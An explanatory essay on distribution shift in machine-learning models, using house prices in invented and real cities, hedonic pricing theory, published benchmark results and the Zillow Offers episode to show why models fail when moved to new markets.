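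average price for a given area = (1.5 + average L) × area

which is 3 × area in A and 6 × area in B.

If the dataset had a column for land value, L, the same shift would be a covariate shift, because P(Y|X,L) is identical in both cities and only the distribution of the features differs. Importance weighting still wouldn't help, because average land values in A and B are ten standard deviations apart, so the supports hardly overlap. But a model that had learned the formula (1.5 + L) × area from sales in A would price houses in B correctly.

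The overall distribution of C doesn't have to change either. Suppose that in each of two other cities, half the homes stand on land worth 1 per square metre of floor area and half on land worth 2. In the first city the small homes stand on the expensive land, and in the second the large homes do. A small home then costs 3.5 per square metre in the first city and 2.5 in the second. The average land value is 1.5 in both, so comparing city-wide averages of the missing variable would not reveal the difference.

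Features and outcomes alone are also not enough to tell whether the mechanism itself has changed. If land in B were worth the same as in A, but buildings there were worth 4.5 per square metre instead of 1.5, homes would again cost 6 per square metre on average, with the same spread, and P(X,Y) would be the same as in the original city B. The three kinds of shift describe how distributions differ, and each can have several causes.

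Missing variables also matter for text. Michel discusses models that detect toxic comments. Some slurs are insults when used by outsiders but not by members of the group that has reclaimed them, and the dataset often lacks information about the speaker.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) produced a shift of this kind with American census data. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and deliberately left out education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. When the researchers added education and retrained the model, again using only West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. They knew which variable was missing because they had left it out, but a developer would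 have to guess.

### Splitting a rise in error into parts

In the toy case with small and large homes, the change in the mix of sizes should raise the average error from 26 to 44. If the developer collects some prices from the target and measures an error of 120, the mix accounts for 18 of the increase. The other 76 comes from conditional shift, meaning that the model does worse on homes of the same size.

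This split depends on an arbitrary choice of which to change first, the mix of sizes or the errors within each size group. The calculation above changed the mix first. Suppose the error in the target is 80 on small homes and 130 on large ones, which gives the observed average of 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 130 = 120. If the developer changes the errors first, the average on the source's mix rises from 26 to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 130 = 90. Conditional shift then accounts for 64 of the increase, and the change in mix for the remaining 30.

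With real data there is a further problem. Comparing errors at the same x makes sense only if x occurs in both places, and many feature values may not. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a constructed distribution S, which covers the overlap between source and target. Its density is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

so it is high only where both p(x) and q(x) are high. Writing R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the model's average loss at x in the source and in the target, they add up three differences:

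1. the average of R_P over S, minus its average over P;
2. the average of R_Q − R_P over S;
3. the average of R_Q over Q, minus its average over S.

The three differences sum exactly to the increase in error from P to Q. The middle difference measures conditional shift, because the features stay fixed while the outcomes change. The other two measure changes in the features.

In the toy case, S contains equal numbers of small and large homes. The source errors average 35 on that mix, which is 9 more than on the source. The target errors average 105, which is 70 more than 35. Moving to the target's own mix adds the last 15. The choice of mix matters only moderately here:

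| Mix used to measure conditional shift | Due to the mix of sizes | Due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Source (80% small) | 30 | 64 |
| Overlap (50% small) | 24 | 70 |
| Target (20% small) | 18 | 76 |

Nobody can sample directly from S, so Cai and colleagues approximate it by weighting cases from the source and the target. They train a classifier to tell from the features alone which of the two a case comes from. If both contribute the same number of cases, each source case is weighted by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target case by the probability that it came from the source. A source case that the classifier confidently identifies as such therefore gets a weight near zero. Because the weights are probabilities, they cannot exceed 1, whereas q(x)/p(x) can reach the thousands. The method needs outcomes from the target, but only enough to measure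 the error there, which can be far fewer than training a new model would require.

Which remedy to try depends on which of the three terms is large. If the first is large, the target has more of the cases that were already hard in the source, and reweighting the training data may be enough. If the second is large, the developer has reason to look for a missing column or collect new outcomes in the target. A large third term indicates that the model does badly on kinds of cases that were rare or absent in training, so the developer needs data on those.

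Cai and colleagues tested this by distorting the ages in their census data. In one experiment, they trained the employment model only on people aged 25 or younger and applied it to the general population. The method attributed most of the loss to the third term, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In another, the training data included all ages but overrepresented young people. The first term was now larger, and reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These were favourable tests, since the researchers had created the shifts and knew the right answers, but the method identified the shifts correctly.

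### Which shifts occur in real tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to real changes of place and time. Their testbed, WhyShift, contains five datasets. Three come from the US census and concern income, public health insurance and residential mobility, and the other two cover traffic accidents and taxi trips. The researchers compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. They highlight seven shifts, and for each of them they split the drop in accuracy of the best version of XGBoost:

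| Task | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
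| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The taxi model's problem is like the price model's in city B. The whole loss comes from similar trips having different outcomes, so reweighting the New York data would not recover it.

The last row shows an artificial covariate shift, which the researchers had to construct for comparison because the natural shifts between places were so heavily conditional. They split Californians into two groups at age 25, then sampled them so that the younger group made up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. None of the resulting 11.2-point drop came from conditional shift, yet it was slightly larger than the drop from California to Puerto Rico. Covariate shift can therefore reduce performance as much as conditional shift, though it is easier to correct.

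The researchers chose these seven shifts to cover a wide range, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is. To show that, they report on 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy dropped by more than 8 points. In the introduction, they write that 80% of these drops are "primarily attributed" to conditional shift, without defining "primarily". According to the body of the paper, conditional shift accounts for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. Namkoong, one of the co-authors, repeats the 80% without a threshold in the slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the expanded version of August 2025, covers 8 datasets, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Its abstract describes conditional shifts as the most common kind but gives no percentage.

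The number 169 is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues also use it for all possible pairs in the seven settings, including those with smaller drops. Neither percentage is possible with 169 pairs, since 147 would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%, so they probably calculated the percentages from a different number of pairs. The 87.2% is still the better figure to quote because it has a definition. Among pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, it is the share in which conditional shift caused over half of the drop.

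All three percentages support the claim that conditional shift dominates the large drops in this collection, but not that it dominates in tabular data generally. The pairs were not independent, because each setting has one source and many targets. Every income model in the California setting, for example, learned from the same state. Selecting pairs with large drops also excludes shifts that did little harm. Liu and colleagues found low relative regret in five older comparisons between demographic groups, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women. P(Y|X) seems to have been similar across those groups.

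Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the main reason for conditional shift in tables, and the move from California to Puerto Rico supports this. The largest differences in P(Y|X) were among people with a college education in fields such as management, business and teaching. Namkoong notes that these occupations depend on language and that the two places have different official languages. When the researchers added a column on English, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Nobody had removed this variable to create the shift, whereas education had been removed in the West Virginia experiment. One case can't establish the general explanation, and a missing column will not always be so easy to identify.

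### A pretrained model for tables

A model trained on enormous numbers of other tables might do better. TabPFN v2 is a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. A user gives it labelled training rows and unlabelled test rows, and it returns predictions without further training. On ordinary held-out data, it has beaten the tree-based methods that long dominated work with tables.

In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared TabPFN v2 with three tree-based methods and three other neural networks. They tested distribution shift using WhyShift and a similar collection, TableShift. TabPFN v2's performance fell substantially under conditional shift. They recommend tree-based methods for general use, and TabPFN v2 for covariate shift, small datasets, or classes that are about equally common. Their definition of conditional shift requires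 P(X) to stay fixed, which rarely happens in natural shifts. In the accident data, for example, 40% of the drop in performance came from changes in the features.

The derivation with the missing cause would predict this weakness under conditional shift. Suppose a user gives such a model labelled sales from A and unlabelled floor areas from B. Nothing in that input indicates that homes in B cost twice as much. A model could learn from millions of other tables that cities often differ in price, which would justify wider error margins, but it could not learn the land values in B that way.

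### Why images may be different

Liu and colleagues expect conditional shift to be rarer in images and text. Pixels or words often contain most of what someone needs to determine the outcome, and in many image datasets a person assigned the label by looking at the image. If the label depends only on the picture, P(Y|X,C) equals P(Y|X) for any unrecorded cause C, so a change in C cannot alter P(Y|X). For example, a photograph of a cat would be labeled "cat" in both Bogotá and New York.

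This is a conjecture, since WhyShift contains only tables. It also depends on the task more than on the type of data. A model that estimates house prices from photographs would have the same problem in city B as one that uses floor area, because a photograph doesn't show what the land is worth. Even when people assign labels from the input alone, they may follow different conventions. Michel's example is that professional translators would translate the same sentence slightly differently.

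A model can also create a conditional shift in its own internal features. Cai and colleagues studied classifiers that identify land use in satellite images. The classifiers were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards, which had a different mix of regions. After ordinary training, most of the drop in accuracy came from a change in the distribution of the internal features. They then tried DANN, which trains a network to produce features that look the same in source and target. DANN reduced the drop caused by this change, but the drop from conditional shift grew, and accuracy on the newer images did not improve.

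For example, if a dataset records both floor area and land value, its features have very different distributions in cities A and B. Removing the land-value column makes the features indistinguishable between the cities, but it also removes the only information that explains why prices differ.

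## Why the same house is priced differently in another city

If the data included a column for land value, a model trained in city A could price homes in city B correctly, but only because the two invented cities share a pricing formula. Real cities may have different formulas. Economists' theory of where pricing formulas come from implies that the numbers in them depend on the local market.

Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, treats a product as a bundle of measurable characteristics that buyers can't purchase separately. A second bathroom isn't sold on its own, but comparing otherwise similar homes with one and two bathrooms shows how much the second bathroom adds to the price. Rosen calls this amount the implicit, or hedonic, price. If a home with characteristics z₁, …, zₙ sells for p(z₁, …, zₙ), the hedonic price of characteristic i is the slope ∂p/∂zᵢ, the extra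 cost per unit of a small increase in i with everything else held fixed. In the invented cities, the hedonic price of floor area is 1.5 + L.

In Rosen's model the slope comes from the meeting of many buyers and sellers. Each buyer has a maximum price for every possible bundle, which depends on income and tastes, and each producer has a minimum price, which depends on costs. A buyer chooses the bundle at which a little more of each characteristic is worth exactly what it adds to the price. A producer supplies more of a characteristic until the extra cost equals what it adds to the price. So, for the people who trade,

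value to the buyer of a little more of i = ∂p/∂zᵢ = cost to the seller of a little more of i

and p adjusts until, for every bundle, the number of units on offer equals the number that people want.

The slope doesn't have to be constant. Rosen points out that two six-foot cars are no substitute for one twelve-foot car. Similarly, a family that needs four bedrooms can't buy two homes with two bedrooms each, so the price of a fourth bedroom can differ from the price of a second.

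Witte, Erekson and Sumka (1979), in *An Estimate of a Structural Hedonic Price Model of the Housing Market*, applied the theory to homes in two steps. The first step, the only one taken by a model that just predicts prices, was to fit a nonlinear price equation, which gave them the implicit prices of dwelling quality, dwelling size and lot size. They then used those prices to estimate the underlying bids and offers.

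### The price of a second bathroom

Suppose 1,000 families are buying 1,000 homes, which are identical except that 300 of them have a second bathroom. The value of a second bathroom is spread evenly across families, from nothing to $40,000. The premium for it will settle at $28,000, because exactly 300 families value it at more than that. A premium of $20,000 would leave 500 families competing for the 300 homes, and at $35,000 only 125 families would want one.

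A regression on these sales would give the second bathroom a coefficient of $28,000. This differs from both the cost of building a bathroom and the $20,000 that one is worth to the average family. In another city, with the same families but 700 homes that have an identical second bathroom, the coefficient would be $12,000. If the families in the first city all valued the same bathroom twice as much because they were richer, the coefficient there would be $56,000.

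A developer who has only the coefficient can't tell these explanations apart. Rosen writes that hedonic prices "reveal little about underlying supply and demand functions". But if all sellers have the same costs and can freely adjust what they produce, price differences equal cost differences. For example, if any builder could add a bathroom for $20,000, builders would keep adding them until 500 homes had one and the premium had fallen to $20,000.

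Rosen ignores resale to keep the model simple, which is a large omission for housing because most buyers move into existing homes. A fixed stock of 300 bathrooms better describes a housing market in any one year. Builders take years to change the stock, and incomes can change faster, so the coefficient describes one market at one time.

### What moves it

Rosen names buyers' income and tastes, and producers' technology and the prices they pay for labour and materials, which often differ between regions. Several other factors affect housing, including land supply and zoning. In a city confined between mountains and the sea, builders can't develop more land when prices rise, so extra demand raises the price of each plot. Zoning can have a similar effect, for example by capping the floor area allowed on a plot, which makes floor space scarcer.

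Property taxes lower what a buyer will pay. Suppose a family gets $1,000 a year of benefit from a second bathroom and could earn 5% on its money elsewhere. It would pay up to $1,000 / 0.05 = $20,000 for the bathroom without a property tax, but only $1,000 / 0.07, or about $14,300, with an annual tax of 2% of the home's value. The coefficient for a south-facing living room can even change sign between cities, because such a room gets the most sun in Beijing and the least in Sydney.

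Comparable estimates of one attribute's price in many cities would show how much this matters, but they are rare. For a partial comparison, Ahmed and Hawkins (2026), in *Residential Price Modeling using Spatially Validated Machine Learning Methods*, fitted separate models to sales in Toronto and in the Pakistani twin cities of Rawalpindi and Islamabad, then measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Most features affected predicted prices in the same direction in both places. Homes cost more near the centre and near high-quality transit, such as a subway or a bus rapid transit line, and less near an ordinary bus stop.

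Price levels are harder to relate between the two countries. The average home in Toronto cost $351 per square foot, against about $273 in the Pakistani cities after adjustment for purchasing power. Canada's national income per head was ten times Pakistan's, so a model developer who scaled Toronto prices by that ratio would value a square foot in Islamabad at about $35. Earlier research that Ahmed and Hawkins review found that buyers in Islamabad care most about water supply and drainage, which a model developer in Toronto would have little reason to record.

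Even within one city and one dataset, a coefficient depends on which other columns the model includes. *Take a Look Around* (Law, Paige and Russell, 2018) fitted a linear model to house prices in London. With size, age and other attributes held constant, going from the fewest bedrooms in the data to the most lowered the predicted price by about 14%. When the model also included a score for how attractive the street looked in photographs, the same change raised the predicted price by about 9%. Both coefficients were statistically significant. The reversal implies that, other attributes being equal, streets with more bedrooms per home looked less attractive, and that the bedroom column had been a proxy for the street's appearance.

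### Both numbers in the formula are prices

The two-city example needs a correction because the 1.5 in the formula price = (1.5 + L) × area may differ between cities. It is what people in A pay for each square metre of building, and it depends on local wages, local buyers and the existing stock of homes, so it could easily be 2.5 in B. A 100 m² home there would then sell for (2.5 + 4.5) × 100 = 700 on average. A model from A that uses land values would predict 600, and one that uses only floor area would predict 300. Recording land value reduces the error from 400 to 100, but the remaining 100 is due to a conditional shift that recording land value does not remove.

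L is an odd feature because it is also a price. Somebody has to obtain it from land sales or an assessor in B, so a model that uses it already relies on information about B's market. The developer could replace L with physical facts, such as the distance to the centre, but would then need to know how much more people in B pay to live a kilometre closer, and can't learn that from sales in A.

Adding columns for average income, tax rates and zoning rules doesn't help either if the training sales all come from A. Where these are the same for every house in the city, each column contains a single value, and no algorithm can estimate the effect of something that never varies. With sales from two cities, each column contains two values, but the cities also differ in many other ways, and an algorithm can't separate the effects of those differences. As with the guarantee for new cities, the number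 of cities matters rather than the number of houses.

### Latitude, postcodes and the neighbours' prices

Location columns are among the most useful in a price model, but many of them have no usable meaning in another city. If homes in A become $10,000 more expensive with every kilometre north, a linear model with a latitude column would add $3 million to the predicted price of a home in a city 300 km further north. A decision tree would split the data at latitudes within A. Every home in the northern city is north of all those splits, so the tree would treat them all as if they stood at A's northern edge.

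*A multi-view contrastive learning framework for spatial embeddings in risk modelling* (2025) reports this behaviour in a price model built from many decision trees. For regions without training sales, the model reused the location effect of the nearest regions in its training data, which produced an unrealistic map of flat patches. The researchers then replaced coordinates with embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize what a place is like. The new map varied more plausibly, with higher values along the German border than in the middle of the region. The researchers had no sale prices for the excluded areas, so they could check only this pattern and not the price level, which is where the error lies in city B.

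Postcodes and district names are only labels. *Homogeneous Feature Transfer and Heterogeneous Location Fine-tuning for Cross-City Property Appraisal Framework* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2018) uses half a million listings from six Chinese cities. Floor area, number of bedrooms and quality of decoration are recorded in the same units and categories in every city, but the location columns name individual residential communities, 1,241 in Beijing and 2,581 in Shanghai. A model trained in Beijing therefore has no coefficient for any community in Shanghai.

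Guo and colleagues therefore split their neural network into two parts. The first part reduces the description of a flat and its building to ten numbers, and a modeller can reuse it in other cities. The second part combines those numbers with the location columns to produce a price, and the modeller has to retrain it in each city. This fits Rosen's theory quite well, since cities can share a way of describing flats without sharing prices. Guo and colleagues call the shared columns "homogeneous", but the columns are homogeneous only in how people record them. For example, a "deluxe" decoration can have the same code in Beijing and Baotou but add a different amount to the price.

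Many price models also use the average price of recent sales nearby, which can help them adjust to a new city. In the invented cities, a model that multiplies floor area by the neighbours' average price per square metre would predict 300 for a 100 m² home in A and 600 for one in B, both correct on average. But the developer can only calculate that average for B if she has sales from B. If she has none and the software substitutes the average from the training data, the prediction for B goes back to 300.

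Other location columns describe a place instead of naming it. For example, Law and colleagues measured access to work by adding up the jobs within 60 minutes, each divided by its distance. Anyone can calculate that number for a new city, but people there may pay more or less for the same access.

### Holding out a London borough

Law and colleagues' study of London prices includes a test on an area not used in training. They grouped about 130,000 sales into 40,470 streets and predicted the logarithm of each street's price. The attributes were the year, the size, age and type of home, the number of bedrooms, and access to parks, shops and jobs. None of these attributes identifies a specific place, so the model can make predictions anywhere in the city. The full model also used a street-level photograph and an aerial photograph of each street.

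In one experiment they split the streets at random, with 70% for training and 15% for the test. In the other they removed the whole borough of Southwark from training and tested the models there. The scores are R², the share of the variation in log price that the model explains:

| Model | Random streets | Southwark | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, attributes only | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.8 |
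| XGBoost, attributes only | 81.7% | 67.8% | 13.9 |
| Neural network, attributes only | 80.7% | 69.0% | 11.8 |
| Neural network, attributes and photographs | 84.7% | 76.5% | 8.2 |

The full model's explained share of the variation fell from 84.7% to 76.5%, so the unexplained share rose by half, from 15.3% to 23.5%. The mean squared error on the log scale rose from 0.05 to 0.08, which means the typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.25 on random streets and 1.33 in Southwark.

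In Law and colleagues' tables, the neural network's accuracy fell by 8.2 points with photographs and 11.8 without, so the photographs cut the loss by less than a third. Their text instead gives falls of around 5% and 15%, which would be a cut of two-thirds. The photographs added more to R² in Southwark (7.5 points) than on random streets (4 points). A plausible reason is that a photograph shows what kind of street it is without the street being named. But a model with only street-level photographs explained less than 4% of the variation in Southwark, so they are useful mainly alongside the attributes.

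Southwark was a gentle test because it belongs to the same housing market as the training streets. Some of those streets were just across its border, and its residents can commute to the same jobs. Even so, the model's errors grew noticeably in these new neighbourhoods. Part of the drop in accuracy could come from Southwark being harder for any model to price. Only one borough was tested, and another might have given quite a different result.

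The direction of the result is more certain, because Ahmed and Hawkins found that random splits overstated accuracy compared with splits into separate areas in both Toronto and the Pakistani cities. They also note that separate areas may contain different kinds of homes. If so, some of the extra error comes from features outside the training range rather than from a change in how the market prices a given home.

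### From one city to another

A direct test would be to train a model on sales from some cities and measure its errors in another city whose prices it was not given. Few such tests have been published for house prices. *Meta-Transfer Learning Powered Temporal Graph Networks for Cross-City Real Estate Appraisal* (2024) calls the cross-city problem "under-explored" and says the earlier appraisal studies it reviews each used data from a single city.

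The closest result comes from work by Arietta and co-authors, described by Law and colleagues, that used visual details in photographs, such as types of roofs and windows, to predict whether house prices at a location were high or low. The predictions did not transfer well between American cities. This is unsurprising, given that the streets the London model scored highest had trees and dense Georgian or Victorian buildings with large white sash windows. These features are signs of an expensive street in London, but many American cities have few Georgian terraces, even on expensive streets.

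Guo and colleagues moved models between cities, but every transfer used prices from the target city. For example, a network pretrained on Shanghai and then adjusted with 12,020 listings from Beijing reached an R² of 0.829 in Beijing, while a network trained only on Beijing's full dataset of 127,441 listings reached 0.816. This is encouraging for a developer who can collect some local prices, but it doesn't show how well the Shanghai model would have done without them. It also doesn't show how much the Shanghai data helped, since a network trained from scratch on the same 12,020 listings might have done nearly as well.

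Their results also show why R² is a poor measure for comparing accuracy across cities. With a separate model for each city, R² was 0.78 in Shanghai and 0.47 in Baotou, a much smaller market. They attribute the low score to a lack of data. But the predictions were closer in Baotou, where the average error was 10.2% of the price, compared with 13.6% in Shanghai. R² compares a model's errors with those from always guessing the average price, and guessing the average works fairly well where prices vary little. A model applied to a city with more uniform prices could therefore make smaller errors and still get a lower R².

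So there is no good estimate of how much accuracy a house-price model loses when it is used in another city without any prices from that city. The theory gives reason to expect a larger loss than in Southwark, because the incomes, taxes and building rules that Southwark shares with the rest of London would also differ.

### Splitting houses by the year of construction

Several machine-learning papers report results on "out-of-distribution" house prices without testing in another market. In *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) used sales from King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. They trained on homes built between 1900 and 1919 and tested on homes from five later construction periods. They justify the split by saying that the way people price homes may change over time.

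The widely used public dataset of King County home sales covers May 2014 to May 2015. A buyer choosing between a home built in 1910 and one built in 1990 therefore did so in the same market, with the same income and mortgage rates. Splitting these sales by year of construction cannot show how pricing changed over the twentieth century, because none of them took place then.

Splitting the data by the age of the home tests whether a model generalizes across types of home within one county. Newer homes can differ from old ones in size, layout and location, so a model trained on the oldest homes is tested on unfamiliar combinations of features. Unrecorded differences, such as insulation or the state of the pipes, can add a conditional shift. The error of ordinary training rose sharply in the later periods, which confirms that the split is demanding.

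In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) trained models on homes built from 1900 to 1950 and tested them on homes built from 1951 to 2000. They normalized prices within each year of construction, which removes differences in the general price level between years.

In the invented cities, such a step could divide every price by the average price in its own city, which is 300 in A and 600 in B. A 100 m² home would then have an average price of 1 in both cities, and a 120 m² home would average 1.2. A model trained on the normalized prices from A would be exactly right on average in B, and the benchmark would show no shift. To turn 1.2 back into dollars, the developer would have to multiply by 600, which she can only get from sales in B. A normalized benchmark can still detect changes in the relative prices of homes,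 but not the failure that makes the price model useless in B.

### Zillow Offers

People often cite Zillow Offers as proof that house-price models fail when conditions change. Through this programme Zillow, an American property website, bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. It had to forecast what each home would sell for three to six months later. In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it announced it was closing the programme, and it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. The company said it could not forecast prices accurately enough.

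Part of this was a change over time. Someone who buys a home in A for 300 and expects prices to rise by 5% before the resale plans on getting 315. If prices stay flat, she gets 300, even if she estimated the home's value on the day of purchase perfectly. Held-out sales from earlier months don't measure this risk well, because prices may have grown at a different rate in those months.

Sellers can cause losses even when the market doesn't change. Suppose a company uses the model from A and offers 300 for every 100 m² home. The offer is right on average, but the owners know what their land is worth and accept only if their home would sell for less than 300. The company therefore buys the cheaper half of the homes. With the standard deviation of 30, these are worth 300 − 0.8 × 30 = 276 on average, so it loses an average of $24,000 per home. The model's held-out error would not reveal this loss,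 because the held-out homes include those whose owners would refuse. This effect, which economists call adverse selection, is probably smaller in practice, because real owners know less about what their land is worth and may accept a low offer to sell quickly.

Managers also decide how far above or below the model's estimate to bid and how many homes to buy. Zillow bought more than three homes for each one it sold that quarter. This added 6,648 homes to its stock, so the same error per home would cause a larger total loss. In October it had stopped signing new purchases for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. A backlog delays resales, so the model has to forecast prices further ahead than planned.

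The write-down combines all of these losses. It is also weak evidence about how well a model works in a new city, because Zillow already had plenty of sales data from the cities where it was buying. Separating the causes would require the company's original forecasts for every home it made an offer on, including those whose owners declined and later sold to someone else. The average error over all these homes would measure how badly the forecasts missed the market. The difference in average error between the homes Zillow bought and those it didn't would estimate the effect of selection by sellers, and comparing the bids with the forecasts would show what the managers had added.

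## Laws of physics and data-generating processes

The amount a second bathroom adds to a home's price can vary between cities because it depends on who is buying and how many homes already have one. Gravity works the same way in every city, and a developer might hope that with enough data her model would learn something equally general. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how much of a dataset the laws of physics determine.

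The physicist Eugene Wigner, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), described laws of nature as conditional statements that allow predictions about the future from knowledge of the present. Classical mechanics, for example, gives the acceleration of every body from the positions of all the bodies. It doesn't determine which bodies exist, where they are now or how fast they are moving, which physicists call initial conditions. On this view, a law holds for any initial conditions within its range but doesn't determine which ones occur.

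In an extract reprinted in *Classic texts* (Brading and Castellani, 2009), Wigner calls the separation of laws of nature from initial conditions an artifice. The world is too complicated to understand completely, so people attribute the complications to something "accidental" and keep a domain in which simple laws hold. In a table of house sales, nearly everything is accidental in this sense, including where the homes are and who wanted to buy them.

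### A rock on the Earth and on the Moon

Someone drops heavy rocks on Earth, times them, and fits a curve to the results:

distance = 4.9t²

with the distance in metres and the time t in seconds. After 2 seconds the curve gives 19.6 m, and held-out drops will confirm it as long as they also take place on Earth. On the Moon the coefficient is about 0.81. A rock there falls only about 3.2 m in 2 seconds, so the curve is wrong by a factor of six.

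Newton's law of gravitation covers both places. Near the surface of a body with mass M and radius R,

distance = ½ × (GM/R²) × t²

where G is the same everywhere. The Moon has about 1/81 of the Earth's mass and 0.273 of its radius, so its coefficient is 4.9 × (1/81) / 0.273² = 0.81. The 4.9 was never a constant of nature. It combines G with two facts about the Earth, which are initial conditions in Wigner's sense, and the curve is a local regularity that holds only where those facts do.

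Nobody could have learned the role of the Earth's mass M and radius R from dropped rocks alone, because both were the same for every drop. Newton could also use the Moon's motion. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/60² = 0.0027 m/s², which is about what its orbit requires. Wigner stresses how weak this evidence was, since Newton could check his law only to within about 4%. The law later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent, and no held-out score would have justified confidence in that level of accuracy.

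Galileo found that two heavy rocks dropped together from the same height land together, whatever their size and material. This relation also holds on the Moon, but the value of the rocks' acceleration on Earth does not, even though both fit the data from Earth equally well.

Galileo also restricted himself to fairly heavy bodies. Wigner considers this the most important step in finding out which conditions matter, since air resistance would have obscured the pattern for feathers. The developer of a price model can't restrict herself to convenient cases, because she has to price whatever people want to sell.

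### What else goes into a dataset

The data-generating process is everything that produces the rows of a dataset. It includes the mechanisms by which causes produce outcomes, how often each cause occurs, which cases people record, and how they measure them. Any of these can differ between cities. Each row of the table below changes only one part of the process in city A. The model from A predicts 300 for a 100 m² home in every row.

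| Part of the process | In city A | In another city | Average price of a "100 m²" home there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Buildings add 1.5 per m² | Buildings add 2.5 per m² | 400 |
| Frequency of causes | Land averages 1.5 | Land averages 4.5 | 600 |
| Selection | The data include every sale | The data include only homes on land of above-average value | 324 |
| Measurement | Area means indoor area | Area includes a garage, which adds 20% | 250 |

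None of these changes breaks a law of physics. In the selection row, even the homes and their prices are the same as in A, and only the list is different.

### The argument from the same physics

Physics is the same everywhere, so it is tempting to argue that a new city isn't really new:

1. The same laws of physics hold in every city.
2. House sales are physical events, involving buildings, bodies and brains, so these laws govern them.
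3. A model that captured the laws would therefore predict prices in any city.
4. So a new city is not really a different distribution, and a model that fails there just hasn't learned enough.

A model of the laws of physics could not predict house prices from a home's recorded features, even though most people would accept that the laws hold everywhere and that house sales are physical events. The laws determine an outcome, or its probabilities, only given the full state of everything relevant to it, and the features record very little of that state. For example, someone who knew all of physics and knew that a home had 100 m² of floor area still couldn't predict its price.

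Wigner makes the same point about physics. He argues that its laws allow predictions only in exceptional circumstances, when someone knows all the relevant determinants of the present state. He considers machines such as radars and nuclear reactors the physicist's most spectacular accomplishment because people build them so that the relevant quantities are known. A housing market isn't built this way, so some of the relevant quantities may be unknown.

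Another reason the same laws can produce different distributions is that P(Y|X) averages over everything the features leave out, such as the unrecorded land values in the earlier example. If the laws are the same everywhere, a given full state leads to the same outcomes everywhere, or at least to the same probabilities. But the laws don't determine how common each full state is among cases with the same features.

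Suppose two archives of 2-second rock drops record the time and distance of each drop but not the place. In the first archive, 90% of the drops took place on Earth and 10% on the Moon, so the average distance is 0.9 × 19.6 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 18.0 m. In the second, half took place on each, so the average is 11.4 m. Every rock obeyed Newton's law, but the same drop time goes with a different average distance in each archive, which is a conditional shift.

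A defender of the argument could still call both archives samples from one universal distribution, but this wouldn't improve the model's predictions. Treating city A's and city B's sales as one distribution likewise made city B in-distribution, and the model was still useless there.

### Would more columns help?

The best reply is to grant all this and record more of the state. There is good evidence that this helps. Adding a column on English removed most of the loss in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, and a column for location would separate objects dropped on Earth from those dropped on the Moon. If the features included the full state, P(Y|X) would be the same everywhere and conditional shift would disappear.

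But no two cases share a full state, so each new house would lie outside the training data, as nearly all the houses in B do once the data include land value. Predicting outcomes for such houses requires knowing the form of the relation between the inputs and the outcome, and the data may hardly constrain that form.

Suppose a developer wants to use 1,000 two-second drops on Earth to predict how far a rock falls in two seconds on the Moon. The strength of gravity, g, varies over the Earth's surface from about 9.78 m/s² at the equator to 9.83 m/s² at the poles, and her drops are spread evenly over that range. She records g for each drop and measures the distance with a typical error of 0.2 m. The true relation is distance = 2g. If she fits a straight line with a free intercept, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.44, because g hardly varies in her data. On the Moon, where g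 is 1.62 m/s² and the rock falls only 3.2 m, the line's prediction is typically off by about 3.6 m. If she knows that the line must pass through zero, since nothing falls without gravity, the same drops give a prediction that is typically off by about a millimetre.

She had the right column both times. The difference came from one fact about the form of the relation, which she knew from outside the data. Nobody has an equally exact theory of how a city's average income or zoning enters the formula for house prices. Some of the determinants, such as the hedonic price of floor area, are themselves results of the local market. Adding columns can also make predictions worse, as latitude does when the model has been trained on only one city.

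Developers should record causes where they can, as the reply suggests. But this works only to the extent that they record what differs between the cities and know how it matters, so it doesn't show that data from a new city come from the same distribution.

### How much can change before a relation breaks?

Economists worried about whether relations found in data would hold under new conditions long before machine learning. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo described a hypothetical series of speed tests with a car on a flat, dry road. The tests could establish a very accurate relation between pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed. But the driver would not learn from it how the car works, and the relation could stop holding as soon as any part of the car changed, whereas the laws of thermodynamics and friction would still apply.

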